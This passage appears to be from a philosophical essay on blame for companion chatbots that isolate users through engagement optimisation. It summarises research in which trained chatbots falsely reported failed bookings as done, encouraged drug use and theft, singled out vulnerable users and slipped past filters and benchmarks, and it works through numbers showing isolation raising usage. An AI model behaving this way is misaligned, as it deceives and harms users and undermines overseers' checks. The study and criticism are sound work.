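Companies also divide knowledge among their staff. Suppose an analyst at a companion company finds that users with busy social lives cancel more often, and builds a "cancellation risk" score that rises when a user mentions plans with friends. A product manager who doesn't know what goes into the score makes it a rule to keep whichever replies lower it. The chief executive sees only that revenue is up. None of them wants to isolate users. Yet if users started going out more, the score would rise and the staff would work to bring it down, just as a team trying to isolate them would.

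The company's procedures treat friendships as a fault to correct, which is a reason to think it wants its users isolated. But a thermostat also corrects the temperature, and nobody thinks it has a motive. A company differs from a thermostat because people can complain to it, and its managers can discuss the complaint and change the rule. If they learn of the score's effect and keep it anyway, it is much more natural to say the company has a motive. By then, however, somebody in the company knows about the effect, so the case for blame no longer depends on the company having a motive separate from those of its staff.

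Many people seem willing to attribute motives to companies anyway. Michael and Szigeti, in *The Group Knobe Effect*, found that people blame groups for bad side effects more readily than they praise them for good ones, even when asked about the group as a whole rather than its individual members. They conclude that ordinary people believe in group intentions. Their findings show how people judge companies but don't establish that companies have intentions. The worry about bias applies here too, since people may attribute a motive to a company because they dislike what it did.

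Blaming the company as a whole may also take attention away from the people in it. Waytz and Young (2011), in *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off*, found that the more people attribute a mind to a group, the less they attribute minds to its members. In one experiment, described in PsyPost's *Can companies, political groups or organizations have a single mind*, participants rated particular corporations, sports teams and government bodies. If people assign responsibility in the same way, saying "the company wanted this" could make it easier to overlook the product manager who never asked what the score measured.

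### Motive and the degree of blame

A defender of the motive view can drop the word "only" and keep much of the view's appeal. On this weaker version, a company that wants the harm is more to blame, but one that knows about the harm, or does not care enough to check, still deserves some blame. The isolating team is then the worst of the four, and the resigned team is worse than the incurious one. This ranking fits Strawson's remark about the degree of resentment and resembles how criminal law grades states of mind.

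It is less clear how much difference motive makes. The chairman and the lieutenant did not want the harm they caused, and participants still rated their blame at 4.8 out of 6. A character who did want the harm could score at most 1.2 points more, so not wanting it evidently did little to reduce their blame. Knobe did not include such a character, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Motive is also a poor guide to the amount of damage. A team that deliberately isolates its 300 users has a worse attitude towards each of them than a team that never checks how its product affects its ten million users, but the second team may have caused far more people to lose friends. An investigator with time for one case might reasonably start with the second team. If the company says nobody wanted this to happen, the investigator can accept that as a reason for less blame and still ask why nobody read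 the conversations.

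## The view that optimisation alone can produce the harm

In all four versions of the companion app, the jealous replies first appeared by accident, while the team was tuning it for longer conversations. The optimisation view tries to explain how this can happen when the measure does not include friends and nobody involved has thought about them.

### How a score can favour isolation

Suppose a training program adjusts the chatbot using only the length of its conversations. The chatbot's replies vary a little, and one evening, when the woman mentions dinner with a colleague, its reply sounds hurt. She apologises, stays in and types for another hour, so the program makes replies of that kind slightly more likely. On another evening the chatbot wishes her a good time and she leaves after four minutes, so the program makes friendly goodbyes slightly less likely. After many thousands of such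 adjustments, the chatbot usually sounds hurt when someone mentions plans, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

Carroll and colleagues describe a way to look for such effects in advance, which is to draw a causal influence diagram. The diagram has nodes for the system's decisions, for the quantity that training maximises, and for things in the world that lie between them, such as the user's mood or habits. Arrows show what affects what. Part of the diagram for the companion app might look like this:

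today's reply → her social life → tomorrow's minutes → score

The system has an incentive to change a user's social life if its decisions affect her social life and her social life affects its score. It would have no incentive to isolate her if it had no effect on whether she saw her friends, or if people with and without friends chatted for equally long.

A diagram is useful only if its nodes are well chosen, and Carroll and colleagues warn that the right choice is often unclear. The oblivious team would probably draw an arrow straight from the reply to the minutes and see no cause for concern.

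*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a recommender whose score may not reflect the user's interests. The system can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that matches her taste and anything addictive, and the system scores one point whenever she watches. A policy of always matching her taste therefore earns the same perfect score as one of always showing addictive content, so the objective does not favour the helpful policy. If the system sometimes guessed her taste wrongly, the addictive policy would score higher.

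Flattery can raise a chatbot's score simply by pleasing the user, who then clicks thumbs-up. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes flattery worse. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is then trained to produce replies with a higher predicted reward. In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(β × reward), where β is how strongly training favours higher reward, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

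In a made-up example, a model agrees with a user's mistake in 30% of its replies before this training, and the reward model gives every agreeing reply one extra point. Training raises that share to 54% with β at 1 and to 76% with β at 2. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts, which is how Chai's app picked its replies.

On this account, optimisation amplifies a bias but does not create it. Agreement earns the extra point if the people who compared the replies tended to prefer it. If they reliably preferred corrections, the same training would usually reduce flattery. In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that such gaps in reward shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derive a penalty for agreement that prevents training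 from making it more frequent, but a developer has to know about the problem to add one.

### Two reply styles over thirty days

A flattering reply can get a thumbs-up within seconds. Isolating a user takes longer, so whether it raises the score depends on how long a period the score covers. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a connected user, who sees friends regularly, chats for 20 minutes a day, while an isolated user chats for 60. Reply style A keeps users connected. Style B is slightly annoying, so a connected user chats for only 18 minutes, but each day it has a 5% chance of making that user permanently isolated.

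Everyone starts out connected. On day t, the chance that a user with style B is still connected is 0.95ᵗ⁻¹, so the expected minutes that day are:

18 · 0.95ᵗ⁻¹ + 60 · (1 − 0.95ᵗ⁻¹) = 60 − 42 · 0.95ᵗ⁻¹

Adding up thirty such days gives:

30 · 60 − 42 · (1 − 0.95³⁰) / 0.05 ≈ 1,800 − 660 = 1,140 minutes

Style A earns 30 · 20 = 600 minutes over the same period.

| Length of test | Minutes with style A | Expected minutes with style B | Users isolated by style B |
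|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 18 | 5% |
| 3 days | 60 | 60.2 | 14% |
| 14 days | 280 | 410 | 51% |
| 30 days | 600 | 1,140 | 79% |

Style B gets two fewer minutes of use a day than style A while the user still has friends, but forty more once she has lost them. A one-day test measures only the two-minute loss, so it favours style A. Over thirty days, the average user is isolated for about fourteen, and the extra use on those days puts style B ahead.

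Isolation could also be much slower. If the daily chance were 0.5%, style B would not pull ahead until day 21. It would lose a two-week test but win a thirty-day one, by 627 minutes to 600. A longer test of the same measure would therefore favour the worse product, which complicates the usual advice to run longer tests, as YouTube did with its "trashy" videos.

Carroll and colleagues noticed a similar irony in 2023. Large platforms seemed to be considering more powerful methods that optimise long-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait. But these methods can also improve those measures through slower kinds of manipulation, which are harder to detect.

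The example assumes that isolated users stay with the app and chat for three times as long. The result doesn't depend much on the second assumption, because style B wins over thirty days as long as isolated users chat for more than about 22 minutes. It depends heavily on the first, because if isolation made people so unhappy that they deleted the app, a long horizon would favour style A. Real data link heavy chatbot use with loneliness, but they do not show that making people lonely makes them chat more.

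### An experiment with simulated users

The most detailed experiment on harm that nobody wrote into the training objective is reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained language model, and trained it further with simulated users' approval as the reward.

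Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations. In some, a user told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, drinking or social isolation. In others, the user wanted help with a booking, advice on whether to try something risky, or an opinion on politics. A language model playing the user rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the new version until the ratings stopped rising.

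At the start, the chatbot behaved well except in some of its advice about risky activities. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained therapy chatbot called this "a temporary loan" and gave advice on keeping the inventory straight so that nobody would notice.

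In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but the user could not see the error message. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the user might not want the trip after all. When users were unsure about trying something risky, it left out the drawbacks. It also came to agree with even the most extreme political views. The researchers found similar increases in harmful behaviour with three Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the original Llama model.

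In those experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is especially unrealistic for therapy. So Williams and colleagues ran the therapy conversations again with a mixture of users. Some had notes describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their habits. The others had notes describing them as independent and did not reward such replies. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

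The chatbot could single out vulnerable users without a description of their weaknesses. In one version, half the users were vulnerable, and the only clue in the notes on each user was a favourite colour, red for the vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to give the harmful advice to users who liked red.

Average results can therefore show no sign of the harm. Williams and colleagues tested their models on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, and the therapy model trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored no worse than the original model. A company that checked its app on typical users would probably judge it safe.

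The researchers then tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This had little effect on the behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that remained.

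### What the simulation leaves open

The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted harm when some users approve of harmful replies, but not how many real users do so. Real people can also change their minds, complain or ask a friend for a second opinion. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up were unrealistic, such as the booking tool that never worked. In the risky-advice conversations, simulated users who went ahead always had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings afterwards. The researchers argue that a small minority of real users could be enough, since the chatbot can learn to single them out. That seems right, provided the minority leaves enough feedback to learn from and their messages distinguish them from other users.

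The experiment also provides little evidence about slow isolation. Its conversations lasted only one or two turns, so it tested flattery and short-term deception. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten turns, training became unstable and did not produce much more harm. They attribute this to their method and predict that better methods will make manipulation more effective. No experiment of this kind yet supports the thirty-day example.

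Some evidence comes from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval taught models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o update is a closer match because it used real thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, though OpenAI changed several other things at the same time. Shapira and colleagues' experiments used preference data, not live feedback from users.

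Williams and colleagues also noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This fits their results, but it is weak evidence because there are only a few such cases and other platforms may optimise for feedback without announcing it.

### Imitation and repeated tests

A chatbot can also produce jealous replies without any score that favours them. Language models learn to write by predicting human text, which contains a lot of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues mention novels as one source. A model trained on thousands of scenes between possessive lovers can produce a similar scene when an app asks it to play a devoted boyfriend. Filtering out such material is difficult because manipulation is often subtle.

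A causal diagram based only on the objective would miss this, because the user's isolation need not affect the score. The remedy is different for the same reason. If a company stopped counting minutes, it would remove the reward for jealous replies, but its model could still write them.

Imitation and optimisation can also work together. The kind of training Shapira and colleagues describe can make a reply more common only if the model already produces it occasionally. A model could first produce a hurt reply to a dinner invitation through imitation, and training on the score could then make such replies common.

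Repeated A/B tests can have the same effect. Suppose a team writes new instructions for the companion every few weeks and keeps whichever version people use more. One version has the companion call the evening chat "our time", and another has it ask where the user has been. If each of ten successive winners lengthens conversations by 3%, conversations end up 34% longer, although nobody has decided to isolate users. The team may not even know why a version won.

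Carroll and colleagues suggest that repeatedly retraining and adjusting a system could push it towards long-term manipulation in this way, even if the algorithm optimises only one step ahead. They do not test this possibility. It is plausible, but people are involved at every step, and any of them could read the winning version before it goes out.

### Whether the system intends the effect

If nobody at the company meant to isolate the woman, the system may have intended to. Several researchers have defined intention in ways that do not require consciousness.

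In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that if you act in order to bring something about, you lose your reason to act once it is going to happen anyway. Their test fixes whatever the action affected at the value the action would have produced. If some alternative action then becomes at least as good for the agent, the agent was acting to affect that thing. A further condition excludes effects that made no difference to the choice. The agent intends the outcome it ranks highest among those it thinks possible.

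A system that has the figures from the thirty-day example and chooses a reply style to maximise total minutes would pick style B. If the user were going to become isolated on the same schedule under either style, style A would produce 20 minutes a day instead of 18 before she became isolated and 60 a day afterwards, for a total of about 1,172. That is more than style B's 1,140, so the system would switch to style A. By this test, the system chooses style B to change her social life, and since isolated users chat for longer, the change it intends is isolation.

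A system that optimises only the length of tonight's conversation might learn to send replies that sound hurt because they keep a user typing. If her isolation were already guaranteed, the system would still send them, because they would still lengthen the conversation. It does not intend to isolate her, although she may lose her friends as quickly as if it did.

Ward and colleagues revise this definition because it can imply that an agent intends outcomes it does not believe it can influence. They also prove that intentions and incentives have the same conditions in a causal diagram. The system must be able to influence the outcome, and the outcome must influence its score. A diagram can therefore show where an intention is possible, but whether a particular system has one depends on how it chooses.

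For systems whose beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues propose looking at how behaviour adapts when circumstances change. A researcher could build a simulation in which users become isolated whatever the chatbot writes, retrain the chatbot there and see whether the jealous replies disappear. This test gives the same answer as the belief-based definition only if the system reliably finds the best policy after each change, which real chatbots may not do.

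*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) takes a definition of direct intent from criminal law. An algorithm directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, and foresaw that its action could cause it. The algorithm must also either aim at the result or have had an alternative that was less likely to cause it. The result need not be likely. Necessary steps towards an intended result also count as intended. In the thirty-day example, a user who stays connected cannot exceed 600 minutes, so isolation is a necessary step to any higher total.

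Many real systems may not meet the foresight requirement. Some algorithms learn which actions score well without predicting what those actions lead to, and Ashton treats them as hard cases. Chai's reward model, for example, predicted whether a user would keep writing, which it could do well without representing the user's friends.

Ashton also defines oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain. A second paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021), adds such side effects to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach. Whether isolation would qualify depends on what counts as the action, because the risk is only 5% for a single day of style B but 99% for three months of it.

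A chatbot's written reasoning might seem to show whether it intends harm. Williams and colleagues gave one of their trained therapy models a private scratchpad and told it to keep questioning its own motives. When a simulated user asked about taking methamphetamine to get through his shifts, the model wrote that it needed to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy", and then told him to take the drug.

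The training cannot have selected for the model's stated reason, which looks like a plan to keep a customer. Each therapy conversation had only one turn, so the model had never received a reward for a return visit. In most cases the model justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and they draw no firm conclusion about intent.

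Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, argue that developers can control how far a system behaves as if it had intentions by limiting its memory, planning or freedom to act unprompted. They propose rating each system on five features, including foresight and persistence, though nobody has yet validated the scale. A low score would not make a companion safe, because a chatbot that forgot everything overnight could still send a reply that sounds jealous every evening.

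### The objection that people chose the objective

A critic might reply that optimisation always depends on human decisions, since people decided to count minutes, chose how many days to count and released the result. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users disagree about why AI flatters them. Many thought it was a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged, a few traced it to training on human feedback, and some held users themselves responsible. These explanations are compatible, since a company can decide to train on ratings for business reasons and get flattery because users reward it.

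The critic is right that people chose the objective, but choosing to maximise minutes of use does not mean choosing everything that raises them. A school that rewards teachers for exam results has not chosen to make them cheat, though it has given them a reason to and can reasonably be expected to watch for cheating.

It can be hard to trace a learned behaviour back to anyone's state of mind. Ashton discusses *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about automated currency trades at about 250 times the going rate. Because the trading programs always gave the same output for the same input, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the relevant one. When a jealous reply emerges from training, no programmer wrote it, so a court cannot look at what its writer knew. It would have to turn to the people who chose the measure, ran the tests and approved the release, who can explain their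 decisions. Chiappetta and Mahari worry that responsibility could disappear, because developers may lack the state of mind that a legal rule requires and the system cannot have legal duties.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness that does not depend on intention, so people can still be blamed for harm they did not intend. This degree starts with how much more likely the harm was under the chosen action than under an available alternative, and falls if the alternative would have required a large sacrifice. In the thirty-day example, choosing style B over style A raises the chance of isolation from zero to 79%. The team can point to the 540 minutes per user it would have given up by choosing style A, but that is a weak excuse for isolating most of its users.

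The calculation can use the risk that a sensible check would have found, rather than the team's own estimate. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a doctor who never read a drug's warnings by the probabilities in those warnings. If a sensible check of the companion would have found a risk of one in a thousand, the company is much less to blame, even if the true risk turned out to be 79%.

The people who choose an objective can also choose a safer one. Carroll and colleagues suggest penalising influence on the user, or training the system as if its outputs had no effect on certain parts of the user's life. In the thirty-day example, a system trained the second way would take the woman's social life as given each morning and choose style A, which gets 20 minutes from a connected user instead of 18. It could still flatter her, because flattery can increase her minutes the same day. This training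 would also help little if the company then compared several such systems by their thirty-day totals and released the one with the highest, because that selection would restore the incentive to isolate her.

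## The view that indifference to users is enough for blame

On the indifference view, the people who choose an objective for a companion app can be to blame for harming users even if they wish nobody any harm, because they did not care enough about their users to find out how the objective would affect them. Suppose a landlord never has the boilers in his flats inspected, and one of them leaks carbon monoxide and poisons a tenant. The landlord didn't want this, but it was less of an accident than it would have been if the boiler had passed an inspection the week before.

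Indifference is hard to prove from the harm alone. The oblivious team might have been horrified to learn that the woman was losing her friends. Its response once it finds out is better evidence. If it removes the jealous replies within a week of the first complaint, it probably cared and did not know. Leaving the complaint in a queue until spring, when it fixes a payment bug overnight, suggests indifference. The resigned team is sorry about the lost friendships but leaves the app alone, so on this view its regret is a weak defence.

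### Influence that ignores a person's reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk has built an account of manipulation on a related idea. According to Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, one person manipulates another if and only if:

(a) the manipulator aims to get the other person to do, think or feel something by some method, and

(b) the manipulator disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the other person may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

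Someone who tells a woman new to a city that a dinner is a chance to make friends is trying to influence her by showing her why she might want to go, whereas a manipulator would use whatever got her to go. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, discusses a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments seem likely to win the election. Klenk thinks this is still manipulation, because the politician cares only about whether the arguments work.

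Klenk's definition, unlike Susser and colleagues', does not require the influence to be hidden. Klenk borrows the example of a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, even though she can see exactly what he is doing. The companion's reply about Friday is a similar guilt trip, so on Klenk's account it could still count as manipulation even if the woman saw through it.

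Klenk originally called such influence "careless". In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, Klenk explained that this meant a complete disregard for whether the method reveals reasons, not sloppiness or negligence. The word still made people think of lazy manipulators, when many manipulators plan with great care, so Klenk changed it to "indifferent". The isolating team, which studied its logs and picked its replies accordingly, was not careless in any ordinary sense. Despite the change, the misreading persists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, which describes Klenk's manipulator as someone who influences people "negligently".

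The hurt reply to the news about dinner shows how the account applies to a chatbot. The app sends that reply because the scoring model predicts it will lead to a longer conversation, and it would send whichever reply had the higher prediction, whatever its content. This meets condition (b). The app would also meet the condition if the winning reply had reminded her that she was exhausted and had an early start on Saturday. That is a real reason to stay in, but it would not be why the app chose the reply.

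Klenk proposes testing for manipulation by asking what would have happened otherwise. The example is a notification from the meditation app Headspace. If its designers would have used the notification even if it gave people no reason to meditate, it is manipulative. (The 2021 paper asks whether they would have chosen it in that case and treats "no" as the sign of manipulation, but its own definition requires "yes".)

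Klenk also argues that maximising engagement displaces the aim of revealing reasons. An app that gives people good reasons to return only because this brings them back is still aiming to bring them back. The argument is convincing for a system that maximises only minutes of use. But many ranking formulas include other terms, and a company could add one for replies that help users think a decision through. Klenk's test does not specify how much weight that term would need for the system to count as aiming to reveal reasons.

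Current chatbots can easily explain why someone new to a city might want to go to dinner, so the further argument that software only learns correlations and cannot grasp reasons at all is less convincing now. Whether chatbots offer such explanations depends largely on what their makers select for.

The 2021 definition requires someone with an aim. Klenk's 2024 version requires only a function, meaning an effect that explains why the design is the way it is. If a subscription page makes it hard to cancel, its function is to keep customers, even if no individual intended that. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), also by Klenk, applies the same reasoning to YouTube's recommender. By this standard, the companion app manipulates the woman in all four versions, including the one with the oblivious team.

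That seems a fair description of the app, but it does not yet make anyone blameworthy for her lost friendships. The influence is aimed at longer conversations, and the isolation may be a side effect. Being indifferent to people's reasons also differs from being indifferent to what happens to them. A team that cares about its users' friendships could still ignore their reasons by training the app to make them feel guilty for staying in. A tobacconist who hands out a frank leaflet about lung cancer with every packet might respect customers' reasons without caring what happens to them. The indifference view of blame is about people like the tobacconist, so it needs more support than Klenk's definition provides.

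### Manipulating without knowing it

Members of the oblivious team would sincerely deny having manipulated anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes arguments from two philosophers that suggest such a denial could still be false.

Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do something and "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". The manipulator need not be aware of having this intention. All four teams have the aim, because they want users to talk for longer. The oblivious team is not reckless under the *Model Penal Code*, which requires awareness of a risk, because it has no such awareness. But people also call drivers reckless if they never think about pedestrians, and the team might be reckless in that looser sense.

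In earlier work, Baron described manipulativeness as a vice of trying to influence people too much or in the wrong ways. The opposite vice is failing to speak up when one should, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home. A companion app could also fail in this way, for example by cheerfully changing the subject when the woman mentions that she has just turned down her sixth invitation. The app would not have pressured her, but a decent friend would have said something.

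Kate Manne, in *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive*, describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks pay her too little attention. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she does not consciously intend this. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

A product team could resemble Joan if it described ten updates in a row as making the companion "warmer" and never admitted to itself that it kept only the kinds of warmth that made people stay in. Some philosophers would deny that Joan manipulates anyone. Even if Manne is right that she does, Joan apparently has a motive that she hides from herself. This makes her a good model for a team that deceives itself, but not for one that never thought about its users' friends.

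The encyclopedia also discusses an algorithm that tries out designs and keeps those that increase engagement. It suggests, as one option, calling the algorithm manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulative influence. This would apply to the oblivious team without assuming a hidden motive, but only if the team should have known more than it did.

### Blame for not knowing

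Ignorance is culpable when a person is to blame for it, usually because they should have found out. To show that the oblivious team's ignorance was culpable, a critic has to trace it to an earlier choice. Suppose the team planned its launch tests in March, included none for dependence or lost friendships, and released the app in June. By June the team had no idea anything was wrong, so if it is to blame, it is because of what it did in March.

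The philosopher Gideon Rosen argued in the early 2000s that this kind of tracing seldom justifies confident blame. He starts from the premise that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if they are to blame for being ignorant. So the team is to blame for the June release only if it is to blame for the missing test in March. But the team also left out the test in ignorance, because nobody realised one was due. Perhaps nobody realised because the manager had decided in January not to hire a researcher, and then the same question arises about that decision. Tracing can end in blame only if, at some point, somebody did what they knew to be wrong. Outsiders can rarely be sure that anyone did, so they can rarely be sure that anyone deserves blame.

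That may be the right result for the oblivious team, but it is harder to accept for the incurious team. One of its employees had raised the worry, but the others may have honestly believed that failing payments mattered more that week. If so, they did nothing they thought wrong, and Rosen's argument would excuse them too.

Rosen's argument would also excuse some people whom few want to excuse. Rosen applies it to ignorance of right and wrong, and discusses an ancient slaveholder who had no reason to doubt that slavery was acceptable. A team that sets out to separate users from their friends might believe, just as innocently, that this isn't wrong. A company therefore can't use the argument to show that only malice deserves blame, because it sometimes excuses malicious people too.

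Critics can instead deny that blame must begin with a knowing wrong. Most people would blame a close friend for forgetting their birthday, even though the friend didn't decide to forget it. They take the lapse as a sign of how much the friend cares. Attributionists would judge the March list in the same way, but they first have to rule out other explanations. A team that copied its list from an earlier product may have done so out of inexperience rather than indifference to users.

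Rosen's condition may also be easier to meet in a company than in one person, because dozens of people may work on a release and only one of them needs to have known that a test was due and let the matter drop. That person would be to blame, but their colleagues would not necessarily be.

### Whether the harm was foreseeable and mitigated

Outsiders usually have little information about what people inside a company knew and when. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose a test that depends less on this information. They would judge a company by whether it recognised its chatbot's tendency to flatter people as foreseeable, reduced it as a safety problem, and refused to let gains in engagement outweigh the risk to vulnerable users, rather than by whether it intended the flattery. They think that some features, such as a warm tone, are deliberate, while flattery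 may emerge from training. They would hold a company accountable for both because it could have anticipated both.

The proposal draws on a six-month study of 18 US adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. All 18 gave interviews, and eight kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with tasks such as schoolwork and gradually moved on to personal matters. Some complained that the chatbot kept prolonging conversations. When one told it to stop asking questions, it sent another message saying it would not bother her. Several had written instructions telling it not to flatter them. A man who had used a chatbot for several hours at a time described something like withdrawal when he cut back.

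If ordinary users can notice that a chatbot keeps prolonging conversations, its makers can hardly argue that nobody could have known. But foreseeing that some users will become attached is different from foreseeing that they will lose friends. The study had a small, self-selected sample and no comparison group. Most participants used the chatbot to fill gaps, such as when therapy was too expensive or friends seemed tired of listening, and did not describe it as replacing anyone. The study therefore gives companies good reason to expect attachment but weaker reason to expect isolation.

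Hindsight is a problem for any test of foreseeability, because harm tends to look obvious once it has happened. A fair test would consider only what the team could have read or tried by the time it made the decision.

Mitigation also has to do more than inform people. Vecchione and colleagues found that many participants already knew about the risks and kept using chatbots because they had no better source of support, so a warning label would probably change little. They propose that chatbots help users stop when they had planned to, slow down when a conversation gets long or repetitive, and direct people in serious distress to other help. These measures could also have drawbacks. Participants valued having something to talk to at any hour, and a strict time limit would cut off someone who has nobody else in the middle of the night.

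The isolating and resigned teams clearly fail this test, because they foresaw the harm and left the replies in place. The incurious team also fails if the employee's worry was reasonable. But the test doesn't cover everything people consider when they assign blame. If the isolating team had removed the replies before release only because a journalist called, it might pass, but most people would still think badly of it.

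### Novels, games and advertising

One objection to Klenk's account is that it makes manipulation very common. Klenk accepts that it counts as manipulative a mother who promises her son chocolate if he goes to bed, and a school that displays healthy food more cleverly in its cafeteria. It also seems to count a novelist who ends a chapter on a cliffhanger and a game designer who rewards players for logging in seven days in a row. Each may have chosen the method for some reason other than to show people why they should act that way.

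Klenk replies that manipulation is not always wrong, though choosing it involves at least a slight fault when honest persuasion would have worked just as well. This protects the definition but makes it less useful to critics of companion apps. If a cliffhanger can be manipulative but harmless, a critic who shows that a companion's reply is manipulative must still show what is wrong with it. Klenk acknowledges that it is still hard to avoid applying the label too broadly to generative AI.

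The relationship between the two sides may explain the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on emotions in drama, or misleading an opponent in a game, may not be wrong. It also reports Patricia Greenspan's view that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. People who buy a thriller have asked for suspense, whereas the woman asked for something like a friend. When a friend sounds hurt, she has reason to think she has hurt someone. But the app sounds hurt because this makes people type for longer, so she is mistaking a retention technique for a sign that she has hurt a friend.

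Advertising and games are harder to judge. Most adults expect an advertisement to try to sell them something, but they may not have accepted an algorithm timing one for the evening after a break-up. A daily reward in a game is usually harmless, yet some players may cancel plans to protect a 200-day streak. If a studio learns that many of its players do this, it seems to have no less of a duty to respond than a companion company would.

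Not caring about an effect is not always enough for blame. A publisher of crime novels has presumably never checked whether its readers cancel dinners to keep reading, and nobody thinks it should. The indifference view is much more plausible if it is limited to effects that people had a duty to consider, but its defenders then have to explain when people have that duty.

### Reasonable care with a new product

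How much a company should check depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and on what the check would cost. Some useful checks on a new AI companion cost little. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose 5% of users would lose touch with a close friend over six months anyway, and the jealous replies raise this to 5.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 31,000 users in each of two groups. Many new companies could not run one. But a team could write 200 messages in which a user mentions plans with other people, send them to the app and read the replies. If the app responds jealously 2% of the time, the chance that this check misses the problem completely is:

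0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

That is less than 2%, for a few days' work. A trial measures lost friendships, which are rare and have many causes, while the 200 messages test for the behaviour that might lead to them. It seems reasonable to expect any companion company to run the message check before release, and only companies with very many users to run the trial.

Test messages can miss an app's jealous replies, which may appear only after weeks of intimate conversation or only with certain users. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment, for example, singled out vulnerable people. Tests should therefore include long conversation histories and messages from users who sound lonely. Vecchione and colleagues argue more generally that safety tests should follow use over time, because a series of replies can do harm even if each one is acceptable.

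Some of this is possible only after release. The company then has a better chance than any user of noticing a pattern, because it has records of all conversations and each user sees only her own. But participants in the study had told chatbots about diagnoses, trauma and money problems, so letting staff read conversations freely would create another harm. The company could instead ask users for permission to read a sample, or survey them about their evenings and friendships.

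Particular harms are harder to foresee when a product is new, which partly excuses the company. But the company also has reason to expect surprises, and so to start with a small group of users and ask them how they are getting on. The excuse weakens after release, because the team can learn what to look for from the first complaint about a missed dinner and can investigate it with very little effort.

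## The view that the harm is structural

Suppose a companion company receives its first complaint about a missed dinner, traces it to its chatbot's jealous replies and removes them. Conversations get shorter, a rival that kept its jealous replies gains users, and investors ask why the company is falling behind. Its managers may put the replies back, and if they refuse, the investors may look for managers who will. The structural view holds that the market would reward the same replies whoever was in charge, so it is a mistake to look only at what one company wanted, knew or neglected.

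### Injustice within accepted rules

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed this idea in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), mainly through the example of clothing. The US department store J.C. Penney bought clothes from an importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who organised smaller factories, which gave some of the work to people working at home. Workers at the bottom of such chains often earn less than the legal minimum wage and typically work 10 to 16 hours a day in busy seasons. The retailer often has no legal responsibility for them. The factory owner can plausibly say that if wages went up, the orders would go elsewhere.

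Young defines structural injustice as a situation in which the combined actions of many people and institutions threaten a large group with domination, or deprive its members of the means to develop and use their abilities, while others gain power or wealth. Most of those involved are pursuing their own goals within accepted rules, and they help cause the outcome without directing or intending it. Some also commit plain wrongs, as when thugs hired by managers beat workers. But punishing them leaves the rest of the system in place, and Young expects two more factories to open for each one that shuts.

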